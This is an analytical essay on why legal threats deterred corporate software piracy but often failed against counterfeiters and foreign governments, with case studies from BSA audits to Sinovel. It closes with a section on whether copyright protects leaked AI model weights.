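In 2010 the BSA said it received an average of 2,419 piracy reports a year. The Census Bureau counted 5.9 million American firms in 2015. Even if every report was about a different American firm, only about one firm in 2,400 was reported each year. The BSA told ABA Journal that it had as many as 500 active investigations at a time, or one for every 11,800 firms.

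The odds have not changed much since. The United States had about 6.4 million firms with employees in 2022, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026). The BSA took roughly 3,200 enforcement actions in a recent year. Even if all of them had been against American firms, they would have reached about one firm in 2,000.

A firm that copied software was more likely than the average firm to be reported, since many firms had no unlicensed software to report. About 2.3 million of the firms in 2015 had at least five employees. If one in five of those had a lot of unlicensed software, and every report was about one of them, each had about a 0.5 percent chance of being reported in a year. That is still much too low for a $40,000 demand to deter the office from copying.

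At the average firm's odds, getting caught would have to cost the office more than $3.5 million, the BSA's largest settlement by 2007, to outweigh the savings from copying. By Becker's rule, then, almost every small company would have copied its software. But only about 20 percent of the software on American computers was unlicensed in 2007, even counting home computers.

It is easier to explain why large customers paid. In Flexera's survey, half of organizations had faced a Microsoft audit within three years. At those odds, a $12,000 penalty is enough to deter a firm from skipping $6,000 of license fees.

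Fear of a large loss explains some of the difference. Becker's full theory allows for people who would rather accept a small certain cost than a small chance of a ruinous one. Suppose the office's owner has $200,000, and losing half her money would always be equally painful, however much she had. Losing $150,000 would then be about 46 times as painful as losing $6,000, though it is only 25 times as much money. She would pay for the software once the chance of a $150,000 award reached 2.2 percent, rather than 4 percent. Most small companies still faced a chance well below that.

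### Testing the rule in a laboratory

*The Effects of Software Cost, Punishment Probability and Punishment Level* (Peace and Galletta, 1996) tested the rule on part-time graduate students, almost all of whom had full-time jobs that involved computers. Each student played a professional making widgets at a cost of $100 each. In every round, they could buy software that cut this cost by $40, copy the software for free, or do without it. The computer then audited some students at random and fined any of those who had copied the software.

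Peace and Galletta ran eight sessions with different prices, audit chances and fines, and told the students the chance of an audit and the fine. In each session, six students made 120 decisions over 20 rounds.

| Software price | Chance of audit | Fine | Average cost of copying | Cheaper choice | Decisions to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5% | $50 | $2.50 | Copy | 31.7% |
| $10 | 5% | $250 | $12.50 | Buy | 21.7% |
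| $10 | 50% | $50 | $25 | Buy | 32.5% |
| $10 | 50% | $250 | $125 | Buy | 10.8% |
| $30 | 5% | $50 | $2.50 | Copy | 64.2% |
| $30 | 5% | $250 | $12.50 | Copy | 32.5% |
| $30 | 50% | $50 | $25 | Copy | 48.3% |
| $30 | 50% | $250 | $125 | Buy | 6.7% |

The students copied more often when it was cheaper than buying, as the rule predicts, but even then they copied only 44 percent of the time. The money was invented and no one's copyright was at stake, so they had even less reason to hold back than people in a real office. But Peace and Galletta gave prizes to students who finished with a profit, which may have made some students cautious.

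The results also suggest that the students disliked risk. According to Becker, raising the fine deters people who dislike risk more than raising the chance of punishment by the same percentage, while the opposite is true of people who like risk. Copying fell from 44 to 18 percent of decisions when the fine was five times as large, but only from 38 to 25 percent when the chance of an audit was ten times as large.

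Surveys disagree about whether the severity of punishment matters. Peace, Galletta and Thong (2003), in *Software Piracy in the Workplace*, surveyed 201 people and found that those who expected punishment to be more severe or more certain had less favorable attitudes toward piracy. Certainty also affected how much control people felt they had over copying. But a 2005 survey of 382 American college students, summarized by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, found that severity was not an important deterrent, while certainty, shame and family disapproval were. Both surveys relied on self-reports. The 2003 survey is more relevant to companies because it was about copying at work, where people may have more to lose.

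All of these theories depend on how likely people think they are to get caught. A company that had seen the "Nail Your Boss!" advertisements, or read about a settlement in its own city, might have greatly overestimated its odds. But Bob Kruger, the BSA's head of enforcement, complained to ABA Journal that people thought the organization didn't exist. He also said some of the companies it pursued were surprised to learn they could owe $150,000 for each work. Companies that hadn't heard of the penalty can't have been paying out of fear of it.

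### Employees as informants

Economists face a similar puzzle with taxes. Rich countries audit few taxpayers and impose fairly low penalties, yet most people pay. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) argues that large firms can't hide tax evasion because too many employees know about it. A large firm needs accurate records to run its business, and any employee who has seen them can reveal the evasion, whether out of anger, on principle or by mistake.

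Suppose that each employee has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the company's unlicensed software in a given year. This figure is only an illustration. If N employees know about the software and act independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

The chance is about 1 percent with ten employees and about 39 percent with 500. A company would need 163 employees to reach 15 percent in a single year.

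A larger company also saves more by copying, but the BSA's demands rose with the number of copies, so the 15 percent threshold would be about the same. Statutory damages don't rise with the number of copies. Licenses for 500 copies of the $300 suite would cost $150,000, which is also the maximum award for one work. Even if the company was certain to get caught, that award would leave it no worse off than if it had paid for the licenses at the start.

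The true reporting rate was probably lower than 0.1 percent. American companies employ about 136 million people, based on the SBA Office of Advocacy's figures. If one in ten of them worked for a company with a lot of unlicensed software, a rate of 0.1 percent would have produced about 13,600 reports a year. The BSA received 2,419, which implies a rate of about 0.02 percent. At that rate, a company with 500 employees would have roughly a 9 percent chance of being reported each year and a 30 percent chance over four years. A company with ten employees would have less than a 1 percent chance over four years. The risk of being reported can therefore explain why large companies paid, but not why small ones did.

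Not every employee knows enough to report the company, either. An architect who uses a drafting program may not know whether the firm bought a license for it. If only five people in the IT department know, N is five, however large the company is. This may be why most callers to the BSA's British hotline were former IT employees.

Kleven and colleagues consider a similar case, in which employees know only about their own pay. The firm can then hide the income of a few highly paid people, but their share of total income shrinks as the firm grows. Unlicensed software is easier to hide in this respect, because five people can install 500 copies.

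Former employees have less to lose by reporting a company, since they no longer depend on it for a job. An ordinary employer also has few ways to keep them quiet, whereas organized criminals can use threats. Rewards can give former employees a further reason to report. The American tax authority pays informants 15 to 30 percent of the tax it recovers in cases worth more than $2 million. The BSA pays less, at most about 7 percent of a $3.5 million settlement.

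Evidence from taxes fits the theory. When Danish authorities audited randomly chosen firms, they found much less evasion in firms with more employees. In the United States, people evade tax on 56 percent of personal income that no one else reports to the government, but on less than 5 percent of income that an employer or bank reports in detail. Large firms differ from small ones in other ways, though, and some of those differences could explain why they bought more of their software.

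### Who saves the money and who takes the blame

The deterrence rule treats a company as one person, but the manager who decides to copy software usually doesn't get to keep the savings. Suppose a manager earns $100,000 a year and thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that unlicensed software will cost her a year's pay. Her expected loss is $100. That is far less than the $6,000 the company saves, but it is enough to deter her if she gets none of the savings. Kleven and colleagues cite a model of corporate tax evasion in which penalties on managers work better than penalties on shareholders, for much the same reason.

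The owner of a small firm does keep the money saved by not buying licenses. This may help explain why Oscar Schachter found whole offices sharing one copy of a word processor, while senior managers at large companies usually bought the missing licenses once they heard about the problem.

Still, many managers copied software. *Developing a Predictive Model of Software Piracy Behavior* (Peace and Galletta, 1996) mentions surveys from the late 1980s in which more than half of managers admitted to it. In the BSA's survey for 2011, business decision makers who often pirated software were more than twice as likely as other users to buy a program for one computer and install it on others in the office, according to Route Fifty's *Surprise* (2012). A manager with a tight budget can benefit from copying even if she doesn't keep the savings herself.

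In the same survey, only one in five frequent pirates in rich countries called the risk of getting caught a reason not to pirate (BSA, *A Tale of Two Markets*, 2012). The BSA concluded that the deterrent was too weak. But frequent pirates don't include anyone who had stopped pirating because of the risk, so the result doesn't show how many people had stopped.

### The reasons that IT managers gave

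In 2017 IDC surveyed 2,300 IT managers in 23 countries for the BSA. It asked them to rank the main benefits of managing licenses well and complying with them:

| Benefit | Share of chief information officers |
|---|---|
| Lower security risks | 54% |
| Less risk of legal issues | 43% |
| More productive IT staff | 35% |
| Protection of the company's brand | 28% |
| Satisfied customers or trading partners | 26% |
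| More productive users | 26% |
| Lower software costs | 20% |
| Less disruption from audits | 19% |
| Better relationship with vendors | 16% |

The BSA calls security, which 54 percent chose, the "primary reason," but the shares add up to 267 percent, so respondents evidently chose two or three benefits each. Legal risk came second and audits next to last. These answers overlap, since an audit can get a company into legal trouble, and we don't know how many people chose both.

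The survey is also a poor guide to why companies first started paying. The managers named benefits, which may not be what persuaded their companies to buy licenses, and the survey came a decade after the BSA's busiest years. The BSA was promoting security as a reason to buy licenses at the time of the survey, and much of its report was about malicious software.

Pirated downloads and counterfeit discs may contain malicious code, so security is a good reason to avoid them. It is a weaker reason to buy enough licenses, since an extra copy of a genuine program is no more likely to be infected than the copies a company has paid for. The BSA points out that countries with more unlicensed software also have more malicious software, but this doesn't show that extra copies of genuine programs are dangerous, since poor countries may simply have more of both.

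Updates and technical support gave companies another reason to pay, especially if they depended on a program every day. Companies also feared being named in a BSA press release that their customers would see. Some no doubt also thought that copying was wrong. Peace and colleagues found that people were less inclined to copy software at work if people whose opinions they valued disapproved.

These reasons can make a weak legal threat much more effective. Suppose support, a good reputation and a clear conscience are together worth $5,500 to the office. Copying $6,000 of software then gains it only $500, so a $40,000 demand deters it if the chance of getting caught is at least 1.25 percent, or about 0.3 percent a year. This threshold is below the 0.5 percent a year estimated above for companies that copied. The BSA's few cases could therefore have deterred many companies that already had good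 reasons to pay, while having little effect on those that cared only about money.

### What a company learns when no audit comes

A company that has gone years without an audit may start to doubt that one will ever come. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a company that doesn't know whether its inspector can carry out many audits. Each period without an audit makes the company more confident that the inspector lacks the capacity. After enough of these periods, any company that isn't committed to obeying the rules will break them, even if the inspector is capable and trying as hard as it can.

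Suppose, to simplify, that an office thinks its vendor is equally likely to be weak, with a 5 percent chance of auditing it each year, or strong, with a 30 percent chance. The office expects a 17.5 percent chance of an audit in the coming year, which is above the 15 percent needed to deter it. After one year without an audit, it thinks the vendor is more likely to be weak and lowers its estimate to 15.6 percent. After two, the estimate falls to 13.8 percent, and the office starts copying even though the vendor hasn't changed.

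If the vendor audits the office after those two quiet years, the estimate rises to about 24 percent. An audit can therefore restore deterrence even if it finds nothing. In Lukyanov's model, a clean audit also improves the inspector's opinion of the company.

Vendors have ways to avoid this trap. The BSA's press releases told companies about cases against other firms, so a company that had never received a letter could still see that the BSA was active. A vendor can also make its audits more regular. Lukyanov finds that, for the same average audit rate at the start, companies stay more worried through a long silence when even a weak inspector can carry out a reasonable number of audits.

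The model fits repeated audits by a vendor such as Oracle better than one-off cases brought by the BSA. It also assumes that the relationship ends once an inspector finds a violation, but a software vendor usually wants to keep the customer. Companies that care a lot about the future may start breaking the rules only after hearing nothing from the inspector for a very long time.

In principle, a vendor could audit fewer customers and threaten larger penalties. Becker shows that this would save money on enforcement without increasing offenses, provided that offenders care only about the average penalty. But harsh penalties also have drawbacks. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) includes such a drawback in its model of an auditor with too few inspectors, giving the example of a hospital whose staff become less productive because they fear large fines. A software vendor risks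 losing customers, as Microsoft lost Ernie Ball.

### When legal exposure deters

Legal exposure deters a company only if the vendor can identify the company, bring it before a court and make it pay. A weakness at any step reduces the threat. Suppose the vendor has a 20 percent chance of finding out about the office's copies and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of getting the office into court. A $40,000 penalty then costs the office $4,000 on average, which is less than the $6,000 it saves.

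Deterrence also depends on how much the vendor can collect. If the office has only $20,000, it can lose no more than that to a $150,000 award, so the chance of paying would have to be 30 percent to deter it.

Vendors are much more likely to identify a company if people inside it know about the copying and are free to talk. Without informants, vendors have to rely on sales records, technical evidence or an audit clause.

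Finally, the penalty has to be larger than the gain from copying. If copying were worth $1 million to the office, a $150,000 award would not deter it, even if the office were certain to get caught.

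## Why did the law not stop criminals and foreign states?

A vendor could usually find an ordinary company, sue it and make it pay. People who sold pirated software for a living were often hard to find, had little money or lived in another country. Foreign governments were easy to find and had plenty of money, but courts could seldom make them pay.

### Sellers who were easy to replace

Vendors went after counterfeiters before they audited anyone. In November 1987, Ashton-Tate, Microsoft, Lotus and four other American companies gave Hong Kong's customs department evidence gathered undercover by private investigators. More than 60 inspectors raided nine locations, arrested 10 people and seized over 20,000 fake manuals and disks, according to Ashton-Tate's *Seven U.S. Companies Take Action to Fight Software Copyright Infringement* (1987). The seized goods were worth HK$2 million, or about US$256,000.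 But the raids targeted nine syndicates and led to only about one arrest for each. Three days later, Ashton-Tate's chief executive said that pirates in Hong Kong sold ten counterfeit copies of its software for every genuine one. It was too early to know whether the raids had changed that ratio.

The SPA had a worse experience in Malaysia. In the mid-1990s, some of its largest members wanted it to spend heavily on fighting piracy abroad. Ken Wasch told the Computer History Museum workshop that listening to them was his biggest mistake in this area. The SPA spent $250,000, more than eight times what it had collected from Hertz, pursuing a few Malaysian pirates, and there were "hundreds more ready to take their place". By 2004 Wasch thought that only Microsoft could afford to fight piracy in Asia.

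Replacement is a much smaller problem with corporate piracy than with criminal sellers. If an office buys licenses for its 20 extra copies, the number of unlicensed copies falls by 20, because no other office starts copying as a result. If the police arrest someone who sells pirated discs, the customers still want cheap software, and another seller can serve them. The remaining sellers may even earn more because they have one less competitor.

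Civil lawsuits worked poorly against such sellers even in the United States. The software rental business that the SPA beat in its only trial went bankrupt without paying it anything. The SPA also sued computer shops that loaded software they had not paid for onto the machines they sold, but by 2004 it relied on customs officials and the police to deal with criminal copying. Prosecution is a threat even to a seller with no money, because it can lead to prison.

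### What prosecutors achieved

In Operation Cyberstorm, which ran from 2000 to April 2002, an FBI agent posed as a software dealer and bought counterfeit Microsoft programs in homes and parking lots around San Francisco Bay. The agent paid $7 to $70 for discs that retailed for $200 to $600. The authorities arrested 27 people.

One of the cases that followed involved Microsoft's cheap academic software. Four defendants had defrauded the company of more than $29 million, and the court sentenced them in 2007, five years after the arrests. Two got five years in prison. Another got 33 months and an order to pay Microsoft $20 million, though such an order recovers only what the defendant can pay. The fourth got a year of probation.

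The FBI also pursued a group that sold copies of Adobe, Autodesk and Macromedia programs online from late 2002 to October 2005. Copyright owners had complained about one website, BuysUSA, and undercover purchases led investigators to several related sites. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brothers Sentenced for Selling More than $6 Million in Pirated Software* (2008) gives most of the figures below.

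| Seller | Sales | Retail value | Restitution | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danny Ferrer | over $4 million | nearly $20 million | over $4.1 million | 72 months |
| Maurice Robberson | over $855,000 | nearly $5.6 million | $855,917 | 36 months |
| Thomas Robberson | over $150,000 | nearly $1 million | $151,488 | 30 months |

Each man's restitution was about equal to his sales. Restitution alone can't deter a seller, because he loses only what he gained, and only if he gets caught. The deterrent had to be prison. A seller who sold as much as Ferrer, with a one in ten chance of getting caught, would on average keep about $3.7 million and spend seven months in prison. Many people would refuse those terms, but a few willing sellers are enough to sustain a trade in pirated software.

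The prosecutions put this group out of business and produced informants, which vendors usually lacked in criminal cases. Alton Grooms, who had helped start some of the websites, cooperated with the investigation and was sentenced to a year and a day. Ferrer agreed to help find other sellers. But the Justice Department gave no evidence that pirated software became scarcer or more expensive afterwards.

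### Xiang Li and the people who supplied him

Xiang Li, a businessman in Chengdu, China, sold much more valuable software through a website called Crack99. His products included programs for designing aircraft, electronics and factories, with their license controls removed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison For Cyber-Theft And Piracy* (2013), he made over 700 sales to more than 400 customers between April 2008 and June 2011. The software was worth over $100 million at full price, or around $140,000 per sale. In 2008 he offered one customer a program for $1,000.

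American investigators found the website in December 2009, and undercover agents began buying from it the next month, but they didn't arrest Li until June 2011. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so agents posed as business partners and persuaded him to deliver software in person on Saipan, an American island in the Pacific. They arrested him at a hotel there, and he later pleaded guilty. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese businessman gets 12 years for software piracy* (2013) reported that he was believed to be the first cybercriminal prosecuted in the United States for crimes committed in China.

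Li probably would have been safe if he had stayed in Chengdu, although an official quoted in *Chinese national sentenced to 12 years in prison for cyber theft*, a press release from the American immigration and customs agency ICE, said Li had mistakenly thought he was safe halfway around the world. Other sellers may have learned from the case to avoid American territory more than to stop selling.

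Li's suppliers also remained free after his arrest. Investigators found that Chinese and Russian programmers formed loose "fan groups", which disabled the license controls and posted the programs on web forums. Li collected the programs, advertised them and guided customers through the difficult installation. When a customer asked who had cracked the programs, Li said that Chinese experts had done it and that he could not reveal more.

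According to the Justice Department, complex industrial software often wouldn't work without help from someone like Li. Arresting him may therefore have reduced supply more than arresting someone who sold copies of Photoshop would have. But the cracked programs were still on the forums, where another dealer could find them. ICE said it had dealt the business "a significant blow" and that Li alone had cost American companies more than $100 million in revenue. Like the BSA's early loss estimates, that figure counts every pirated copy as a lost sale.

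Many of the customers were easier to reach than Li, since people in the United States made more than a third of the purchases. Cosburn Wedderburn, a NASA engineer, bought twelve programs worth over $1.2 million and put them on a NASA network. Wronald Best, the chief scientist of a Kentucky military contractor, bought ten programs worth over $600,000 and used them to design parts for Patriot missiles and the president's helicopter. Both men had careers to lose, but they must have thought a seller in China was unlikely to report them. That changed once agents got inside Li's business, and a court sentenced Best a few months before Li. Catching a foreign seller can therefore frighten domestic buyers even if other sellers take his place.

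Vendors sometimes succeeded in China too. Police arrested the maker of a popular pirated version of Windows XP in August 2008 after Microsoft complained to the authorities, according to Mondaq (2018). Microsoft also sued a large Beijing computer dealer over pirated software on its machines and won 461,409 yuan ($67,546). The award was meaningful for one dealer but would have covered only about a quarter of the cost of the SPA's campaign in Malaysia.

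### A government that accepts lawsuits

A government can use unlicensed software for the same reasons a company does, such as poor records. Whether the vendor can sue depends on sovereign immunity. The United States has waived its immunity from copyright claims, but the copyright owner must sue in the Court of Federal Claims and can recover only compensation or minimum statutory damages, not damages meant as punishment.

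Bitmanagement, a German company, tested this law in a dispute with the US Navy. It made a program for viewing 3D graphics, which the Navy used for virtual tours of its bases. The Navy had paid for a little over a hundred copies by 2012. It then switched to a floating license, which let it install the program on any number of computers as long as no more than 20 people used it at once. Another program, Flexera, was supposed to enforce the limit.

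In 2013 the Navy began installing the program widely, and it eventually made 429,567 copies. Flexera did not work as intended, so nothing limited the number of users. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016. The trial court ruled for the government, but in 2021 an appeals court ruled for Bitmanagement. The appeals court held that the Navy had an implied license to copy the program on the condition that Flexera limited its use. The Navy had not met that condition, so it had infringed the copyright.

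Bitmanagement asked for $200 for every copy, a total of $85,913,400. The trial court instead asked what license the two sides would have negotiated in 2013. Usage logs showed that few people ever opened the program, and Bitmanagement was short of money and sold only a few licenses a year. The court decided that the Navy would have bought 597 licenses for individual users at $200 each and another 100 floating licenses at $350 each:

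597 × $200 + 100 × $350 = $154,400

In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the award, about 36 cents per copy. The judges noted that Bitmanagement had focused on the number of copies and offered little evidence of its own about their use. The trial judge had been drawn to the argument that the Navy benefited from having the program ready on so many machines, but the company never put a price on that benefit.

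Charging for use is reasonable if most copies sat unopened, but the award is a very weak deterrent. After more than eight years of litigation, the Navy had to pay roughly what the court thought it should have paid in the first place, plus an amount for the delay. If that is the worst that can happen, an agency loses little by waiting for a vendor to complain. Governments do have other reasons to obey licenses, such as spending rules and embarrassing headlines, and the Navy had at least tried to limit its use of the software.

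### A government that doesn't answer

Foreign governments are harder to sue. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act makes them immune unless an exception applies. One exception covers commercial activity, including some acts abroad that have a direct effect in the United States.

The best-known software case against China involved CYBERsitter, a program that helps parents block websites. In May 2009, Chinese officials ordered that every computer sold in the country include a filtering program called Green Dam. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that thousands of lines of its code matched CYBERsitter's. They also found an announcement of a CYBERsitter upgrade in the code, apparently left by mistake. *China Hack Attack Drives California Firm to Brink* (2012), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Treasury & Risk, reports that a later analysis found four of Green Dam's five active filters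 were almost exact copies of CYBERsitter's.

In January 2010, Brian Milburn, who owned the eight-person company behind CYBERsitter, sued the Chinese government, the two Chinese developers of Green Dam and seven computer makers, including Sony and Lenovo. He sought $2.2 billion, the price of about 55 million copies at $39.95 each.

China never appeared in court. An ordinary defendant that ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default, but the law gives foreign governments more protection. Stengel (2017), in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explained that a judge must still check whether an absent government is immune. The plaintiff must also support the claim with better evidence than an ordinary default would require. In a different case, *Prince et al v. The Government of the People's Republic of China* (2017), a federal court in New York refused to grant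 a $34 million default judgment because the plaintiff had not met this standard.

Sovereign immunity did not block Milburn's case. The judge declared China in default and rejected the computer maker Haier's argument that China was immune. In *CYBERSITTER, LLC v. People's Republic of China* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that an activity is commercial if a private party could do it, whatever the government's purpose. China had allegedly paid about $6.9 million for a one-year license to distribute Green Dam and then charged computer makers to use it, which a company could also have done. The effect in the United States was direct because the injury fell on Milburn's business in California.

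The ruling did not help Milburn collect anything from China. Sony settled in July 2011, and Lenovo and other computer makers followed in February 2012, according to Law360's *CYBERsitter, LLC v. The People's Republic of China et al*. The amounts were confidential, and Milburn's lawyer said the Chinese government was not part of the settlement. The court then dismissed the case without deciding what China owed. The large computer makers had business in the United States to protect, and their lawyers responded to letters. China's only known response was a note urging the State Department to have the suit dismissed.

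Even if Milburn had won a judgment against China, he would have had to find something to seize. Creditors can generally seize a foreign state's property only if it is in the United States and used for commercial activity there, which excludes embassies, as Baker McKenzie's *International Litigation* (2010) explains. In 2014, Debbie and Max Walters were still trying to enforce a $10 million default judgment against China from a court in Missouri. According to Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2014), China ignored an order to produce documents. The judge decided that she could hold it in contempt and told it to comply or explain why she should not fine it. But if China refused to pay, a fine would be as hard to collect as the original judgment.

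Suing also seems to have been dangerous for Milburn. Hackers broke into his company's network 12 days after he first spoke publicly of legal action, and his law firm was attacked six days after he sued. His servers kept failing, most online orders did not go through on some days, and the company lost an average of $58,000 a month. A security researcher later traced the tools to a Shanghai group that, according to leaked American cables, was linked to China's military. He could not determine what the hackers wanted, and some of the failures may have been accidental. Still, a vendor that audits an engineering firm does not have to worry that the firm will respond like this.

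### Theft directed from abroad

Sovereign immunity can protect a government more when it steals software secretly than when it distributes a product. The commercial exception to immunity applied to Green Dam because China had licensed and distributed the program as a software company would. Hacking to obtain a program is harder to describe as ordinary commerce.

In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of a suit by an Ethiopian-born American who accused Ethiopia of a cyberattack. The law firm Anderson Kill wrote that such decisions protect governments that deliberately attack people and companies in the United States, as long as they plan the attacks abroad. The firm thought the court had misread a less settled area of law, and it encouraged other victims to keep suing.

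A company accused of theft has less protection, even if it is large and based in China. Sinovel, a maker of wind turbines, was once the biggest customer of AMSC, an American supplier. According to Orrick, a law firm, Sinovel paid a former AMSC employee to copy the software its turbines used, and then canceled about $800 million of business with AMSC. In 2013 American prosecutors charged Sinovel, two of its employees and the former AMSC employee, who had worked for an AMSC subsidiary.

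A jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel in January 2018. The judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and imposed a fine of $1.5 million, the most the law allowed. Sinovel had agreed to pay AMSC far more, $57.5 million, in a settlement. It had paid $32.5 million of this by July, as DelGatto (2018) reported in *Sinovel Fined for AMSC Trade Secret Theft*. The judge made paying the remaining $25 million a condition of a year's probation. Sinovel also had to pay $850,000 to other victims, who were turbine operators in Massachusetts, according to Orrick.

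Sinovel may have paid partly because it wanted to do business abroad, since a company with a criminal conviction and an unpaid debt would struggle to sell turbines in America. But the evidence is mixed. Prosecutors said that Sinovel "fled from the United States" in 2013 to avoid the case, according to BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case*, but it settled anyway. Caixin Global's *Sinovel to Pay More Than $50 Million in Trade-Secrets Case* (2018) reported that it would pay in renminbi to AMSC's Chinese subsidiary, so AMSC could collect in Sinovel's own country without an American court seizing anything.

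The payments were also small compared with the harm, at just under $60 million, or about 11 percent of AMSC's losses. Sinovel's gain may have been much smaller than AMSC's loss, since a canceled order saves the buyer money but also leaves it without the parts. Even so, a company that badly wanted to steal would have little reason not to if it expected to pay 11 percent of the damage five years after being charged.

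### Trade pressure instead of lawsuits

American vendors could also ask their own government to press foreign governments about piracy in trade talks. Under Special 301, a part of American trade law, the United States names countries that it thinks protect intellectual property poorly, and it can then threaten them with trade penalties. According to Lu and Weber (2008), the United States listed China in 2005, and China responded by changing its laws and regulations. They also cite an argument that the Chinese government faced pressure at home against strict enforcement.

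In 2006, shortly before President Hu Jintao visited the United States, China required computer makers to install a licensed operating system on new machines. It also told companies to run licensed software if they wanted government business, according to Internet News' *Microsoft's Piracy Fight Gains Momentum in China*. A company could ignore an American vendor's letter, but it would worry much more about losing the government as its largest customer.

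Foreign pressure only partly explains the change. Directions on Microsoft's *Chinese PC Makers to Ship Legal OSs* (2006) said that China also feared piracy would cripple its own software industry. A government has more reason to enforce copyright when its country's companies hold some of the copyrights.

China began another campaign in late 2010, as Hu prepared to meet President Obama. Yan Xiaohong, a copyright official, promised that all central government offices would use licensed software by the end of May 2011 and all local ones by the end of October, according to *China says makes progress on use of copyrighted software*. By mid-2012, the central and provincial governments had spent more than 1 billion yuan (about $157 million). CNIPA's *China Equips Governmental Agencies with Genuine Software* lists 158,823 operating system licenses and 506,693 copies of office software among the purchases.

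The campaign spent nearly three times what the BSA had collected worldwide in settlements in 2006. Some of the money went to Chinese vendors, though Yan said foreign ones received equal treatment. Trade pressure seems to have led the Chinese state to buy more licenses than lawsuits could have. It also cost vendors less than suing ministries one at a time would have.

Later official figures suggest further progress. China IPR's *Dueling Software Data in the Spring and a Changing Tech Environment* (2015) reports that Chinese government bodies bought 826,700 licenses in 2014 for 461 million yuan, or about $90 each. According to China IP News' *China Spent 492 Million Yuan in Authorized Software in 2015*, almost 93 percent of the departments and public institutions under the central government had finished switching to licensed software by 2015.

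These figures come from the government that was promising to comply. They count purchases and completed inspections, so they can miss an office that buys 100 licenses but has 150 copies. The state was in effect auditing itself, but a foreign vendor could not threaten to sue it if the count was wrong.

The BSA's estimates of piracy in China as a whole are much less encouraging. They don't separate out government offices, but the BSA's data for 2007 allow a rough check on larger organizations. According to the *2007 Global Piracy Study*, consumers and small businesses made up two-thirds of China's computer market, and the national piracy rate was 82 percent. Suppose that all their software was unlicensed and that larger organizations installed as many programs per computer. If x is the piracy rate in those larger organizations,

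2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × x = 82%

x = 46%

If some consumers and small businesses paid for their software, the piracy rate in larger organizations must have been even higher. That is hard to reconcile with a successful campaign, although large private companies and state-owned enterprises may have pirated more than government offices. The BSA believed that piracy was falling in government and large enterprises, but complained about state-owned companies.

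*Software Piracy Rate Drops to 15% in 2008* (China IP News, 2013) reports a Chinese survey that put the national piracy rate at 15 percent in 2008, down from 20 percent the year before. The BSA's estimates for 2007 and 2009 were around 80 percent. The two must have measured different things, and each suited the side that published it.

Sales provide some independent evidence of an effect. The market for legal software in China grew by 88 percent in 2006, to nearly $1.2 billion, according to Internet News' *Software Piracy Rates Fall in China, Russia*. The BSA credited the government's purchases, the agreements with computer makers, and public education. As in the United States, preinstalled software could explain much of the change.

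State-owned companies remained a problem, and the BSA lobbied for years before China promised in trade talks to curb their use of unlicensed software. By March 2015 Microsoft was taking a different approach with Chinese consumers, offering a free upgrade to Windows 10 even to those with unlicensed copies, as Rigby and Carsten (2015) reported in *Microsoft tackles China piracy with free upgrade to Windows 10*.

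Trade pressure does not work against a country that the United States already embargoes. Sanctions can also make it impossible for customers there to buy a lawful license. Li's buyers included people in embargoed countries in the Middle East.

### Where deterrence failed

The groups fail different conditions for deterrence, and some fail several:

| Group | Identify | Bring to court | Collect | Penalty exceeds gain |
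|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sellers in the United States | Usually | Yes | Often not | Only through prison |
| Sellers abroad | Usually | Rarely, unless they travel | Rarely | Yes, if caught |
| Cracking groups abroad | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if caught |
| The US government | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foreign governments using software | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Seldom tested |
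| Foreign governments stealing software | With difficulty | Rarely | Rarely | Seldom tested |

Sellers are easier to identify than cracking groups because they have to advertise. It is harder to identify a foreign government as a thief than as a user, partly because its employees can't safely call a hotline to report the theft. An official who reveals a state hacking operation may go to prison, a more serious risk than the job loss an American office worker may face for reporting unlicensed software.

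Vendors did best when the piracy also involved people or companies with more to lose in a country where they could be sued or prosecuted. Milburn got money from computer makers but not from China. American prosecutors had to wait for Li to fly to Saipan, but they could prosecute his customers in the United States.

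## What can an AI developer do in law when its weights leak?

A developer whose weights leak can sue for copyright infringement, theft of trade secrets or breach of contract, and it can ask prosecutors to bring criminal charges. Software vendors relied heavily on copyright, but copyright may not cover weights at all. The developer's best civil claims are probably under trade secret law and its contract with the customer. Both claims are much stronger against whoever leaked the weights than against people who download them later.

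Suppose a bank runs a developer's closed model on its own premises. One of the bank's engineers copies the weights and posts them on a public website, where a startup finds them and starts selling access to the model. The developer wants to collect compensation, shut down the startup, and get the file off the internet.

### Are weights protected by copyright?

Copyright would be the most useful claim against the startup, which never agreed to a license. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that American copyright law probably doesn't protect weights.

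Henderson and Lemley's main reason is that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material if a machine, rather than a person, determined its creative elements. It compares prompting an AI model to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, because engineers choose the data and the training method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers.

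Their other reason is that copyright doesn't cover a process or a method of operation, however someone writes it down, and weights are arguably a process for turning an input into an output.

A developer could reply that ordinary programs also reach customers as long strings of numbers that nobody typed, and courts have treated copying them as infringement since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley answer that those numbers are a translation of code a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. That answer is good for any single weight but less convincing for the model as a whole, since engineers can deliberately train a model to have certain traits, such as a particular political viewpoint. No court has decided how much control of that kind is enough for copyright protection.

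The developer could also claim that the weights are a compilation of its training data. American law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and collecting everything available on the internet involves little selection. The argument is also risky, because the developer would have to claim that its model contains copies of the training data, which is what authors say when they sue AI companies.

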